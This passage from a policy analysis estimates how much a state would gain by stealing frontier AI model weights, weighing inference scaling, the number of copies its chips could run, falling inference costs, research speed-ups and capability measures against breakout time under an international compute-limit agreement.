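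The rule doesn't hold everywhere. Ord expects extra inference to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and with tasks that take people a long time. Many methods also reach a plateau where more compute adds nothing, and getting past it takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, whereas OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Post-training produces much of the ability to benefit from long reasoning, which is another reason a finished model is worth more than a base model.

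The same rule can be used to estimate the value of the theft. Suppose the state can download a free model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a fifth of the stolen model's level. By Ord's rule, it could match the stolen model by using ten times as much inference compute on each task. A state that needs only a few difficult answers might do that instead of stealing the weights. But a state that runs the model constantly would save nine tenths of its inference compute on every task by using the stolen weights. Heavy use of inference therefore makes the leaders' weights more valuable to steal, unless they are hardly better than the free ones.

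The rule is a problem for an agreement based on training limits. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times the inference (the formula gives 6 × 10^26). MIRI's draft would allow that model with approval, because its ban begins at 10^24. Scher and colleagues list methods that make much better use of inference among the innovations that would put their agreement at major risk, and they worry there might be little warning.

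### How many copies a thief could run

The number of copies depends on chips in a different way from training time. At full arithmetic efficiency, the chips produce:

tokens per second = N × f × u / c

N, f and u mean the same as in the breakout formula, and c is the compute needed per token. At two FLOP per active weight, a model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 20 percent utilisation, 500,000 H100e would produce at most 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, enough for 10 million copies generating 50 tokens a second each. A thief with 1,000 H100e could run 20,000 copies at that speed, even though the thief would need more than a century to train the model with the state's methods in the worked example.

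These inputs are in line with estimates for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company has about 480,000 H100e for running models, that GPT-5 uses 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and that utilisation is 5 to 30 percent. With 500,000 H100e, those ranges give between 800,000 and 30 million copies.

Memory limits reduce the number of copies further. A model generates each token using a stored record of the text it has processed so far, called the KV cache, and every copy needs its own. Running ten million copies on 500,000 H100e would mean fitting 20 on each H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose each copy is processing 262,000 tokens of text and the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies a lot with the model's design. Each copy then needs 26 gigabytes, so an H100 has room for only three, even if the weights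 take up none of its memory. That would cut the total from 10 million to 1.5 million, and the small thief's from 20,000 to 3,000.

Memory bandwidth imposes a similar limit. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read a 26-gigabyte cache about 128 times. Each token takes one pass through the cache, so the chip can run two or three copies at 50 tokens a second each. Developers loosen this limit by compressing the cache or having the model read only parts of it.

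AI agents, which work through many steps without supervision, normally have long contexts. More than 85 percent of the tokens that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from text they have already read, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing that text takes little arithmetic but requires keeping it in memory.

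As Nvidia's H20 showed, H100e is a poor guide to how well chips run a model. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report on Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, says that Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, although its lead in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller. The index assumes a cached context of 262,000 tokens and measures what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with Kimi K3, the output was about half the calculated figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two states with the same stock in H100e could therefore run very different numbers of copies of a model, depending on how new their chips are.

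The choice of model matters even more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipments through 2027 could support enough chips to run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state that stole a frontier model might therefore be able to run only a tenth to a sixtieth as many copies of it as of a free model. For work that the free model does well enough, the state would have little reason to use the stolen one.

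The number of copies is still a poor measure of how much work they do. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. The table shows how many such tasks the chips could complete in an hour if memory were not a limit. The last row applies the 27-fold increase from Ord's rule to the higher token count.

| Tokens per task | 500,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e |
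|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 million | 36,000 |
| 1 million | 1.8 million | 3,600 |
| 27 million | 67,000 | 133 |

With long reasoning, the small thief has the equivalent of 133 people working around the clock, before allowing for memory. That would be plenty for some kinds of misuse but far too few to replace a leading AI company's staff. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy would take more than six days to finish one of these tasks, unless several copies could share the work.

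### How long the inference burden lasts

The newsletter article about Ord's estimate also disputes how long high inference costs last. It responds to a later essay of his, but its reply also applies to his earlier argument. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 after two years.

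At a fall of five- to tenfold a year, a hundredfold inference penalty would disappear in two to three years. According to the article, though, part of that fall comes from small distilled models that do better on benchmarks than in practice, and there may be a minimum size below which a model can't do general work as an agent.

A thief might not benefit fully from falling costs. Costs fall partly because chips and the software for running models improve, and a thief can use those improvements with stolen weights. But they also fall because developers train newer models that are smaller or reason more concisely, as GPT-5.2 did in the comparison above, and this doesn't improve the stolen model. To keep up, the thief would have to distil the stolen model into a smaller one or train it to use fewer tokens. If it used other developers' cheaper models instead, it would no longer need the stolen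 one. Under an agreement that banned research into better methods, costs would probably fall more slowly for everyone, and Ord's burden would last longer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questions whether the burden is rising. Its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute per task. They may need to reason longer to solve the same task, or people may give them larger tasks. Only the first supports Ord's argument. Redwood also estimates in another post that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. A thief with a similar model could probably afford most work within its reach. The exception is a task just beyond the model's normal ability, where using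 more inference to make up for less training, as Ord describes, is most tempting and most expensive.

### When the stolen model does research

The breakout formula counts the stolen model only as training the thief no longer has to do. If the model also helps the thief's researchers find better training methods, the remaining work goes faster too. The table shows how much this could matter in the worked example if the state's efficiency would triple each year without the model's help. The table assumes, generously, that the state can apply each improvement to the training run immediately.

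| What the state has | Threshold at 5 × 10^27 | Threshold at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| No stolen model | 427 days | 140 days |
| Stolen weights, no research help | 402 days | 77 days |
| Stolen weights, methods improve 50% faster | 334 days | 73 days |
| Stolen weights, methods improve twice as fast | 289 days | 70 days |

With the distant threshold, subtraction alone gives a saving of 25 days, but the saving would be 138 days if the model doubled the pace of the state's research. With the nearer threshold, the same doubling adds only a week, because the run ends before faster research has much effect. So subtraction understates the saving most when the threshold is distant, which is also when it makes the theft look least important.

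The speed-ups in the table are assumptions. *AI 2027* assumed the 50 percent figure for its Agent-1. Redwood Research estimates that AI labour costs 3 percent as much as human labour, which suggests that AI is already cheap enough for large-scale use in research, at least for tasks within a model's range. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total, so even 1,000 H100e could in theory run more copies of a model than these laboratories have employees.

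But experiments need chips too, and a chip running a copy of the stolen model can't also be testing that copy's ideas. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. It is reasonable to assume that a model stolen today would modestly help a thief's research, but this evidence doesn't support assuming that each improvement would lead to a larger one.

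### Measuring a head start by ability

Analysts could instead measure the stolen model by what it can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rates finished models, so it reflects gains from post-training and long reasoning that a count of pretraining FLOP misses.

As Epoch AI points out, though, an index value is abstract on its own. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini at a medium reasoning setting a value of about 142, which corresponded to scores of 78 percent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath. A government could not judge from either score whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and a general average can also hide one dangerous skill.

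Analysts also cannot find the remaining work by subtracting one index value from another. They would first have to convert points into compute, and that conversion depends on a slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues could estimate only roughly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's task horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a software task that would take an expert two hours. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred this measure because it has a concrete meaning. For research help, it is more informative than a FLOP count because it gives some idea of which jobs the thief could hand over to the model.

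The horizon is measured mainly on software tasks, so it is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology or persuasion. It also uses a 50 percent success rate, which is good enough for a thief who can check the results and try again, but not for an operation that has to work the first time. It doesn't measure how many copies the thief can run, although analysts could report the cost per task alongside it, as Redwood Research does.

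Converting a horizon into breakout time has the same problem as calendar lag. If the stolen model has an eight-hour horizon and the threshold is 64 hours, the thief needs three more doublings. Eight hours is an eighth of the threshold, but reaching it didn't necessarily take an eighth of the training work. The time the remaining doublings take depends on the thief's chips and methods, so the analyst would still need an estimate of effective compute.
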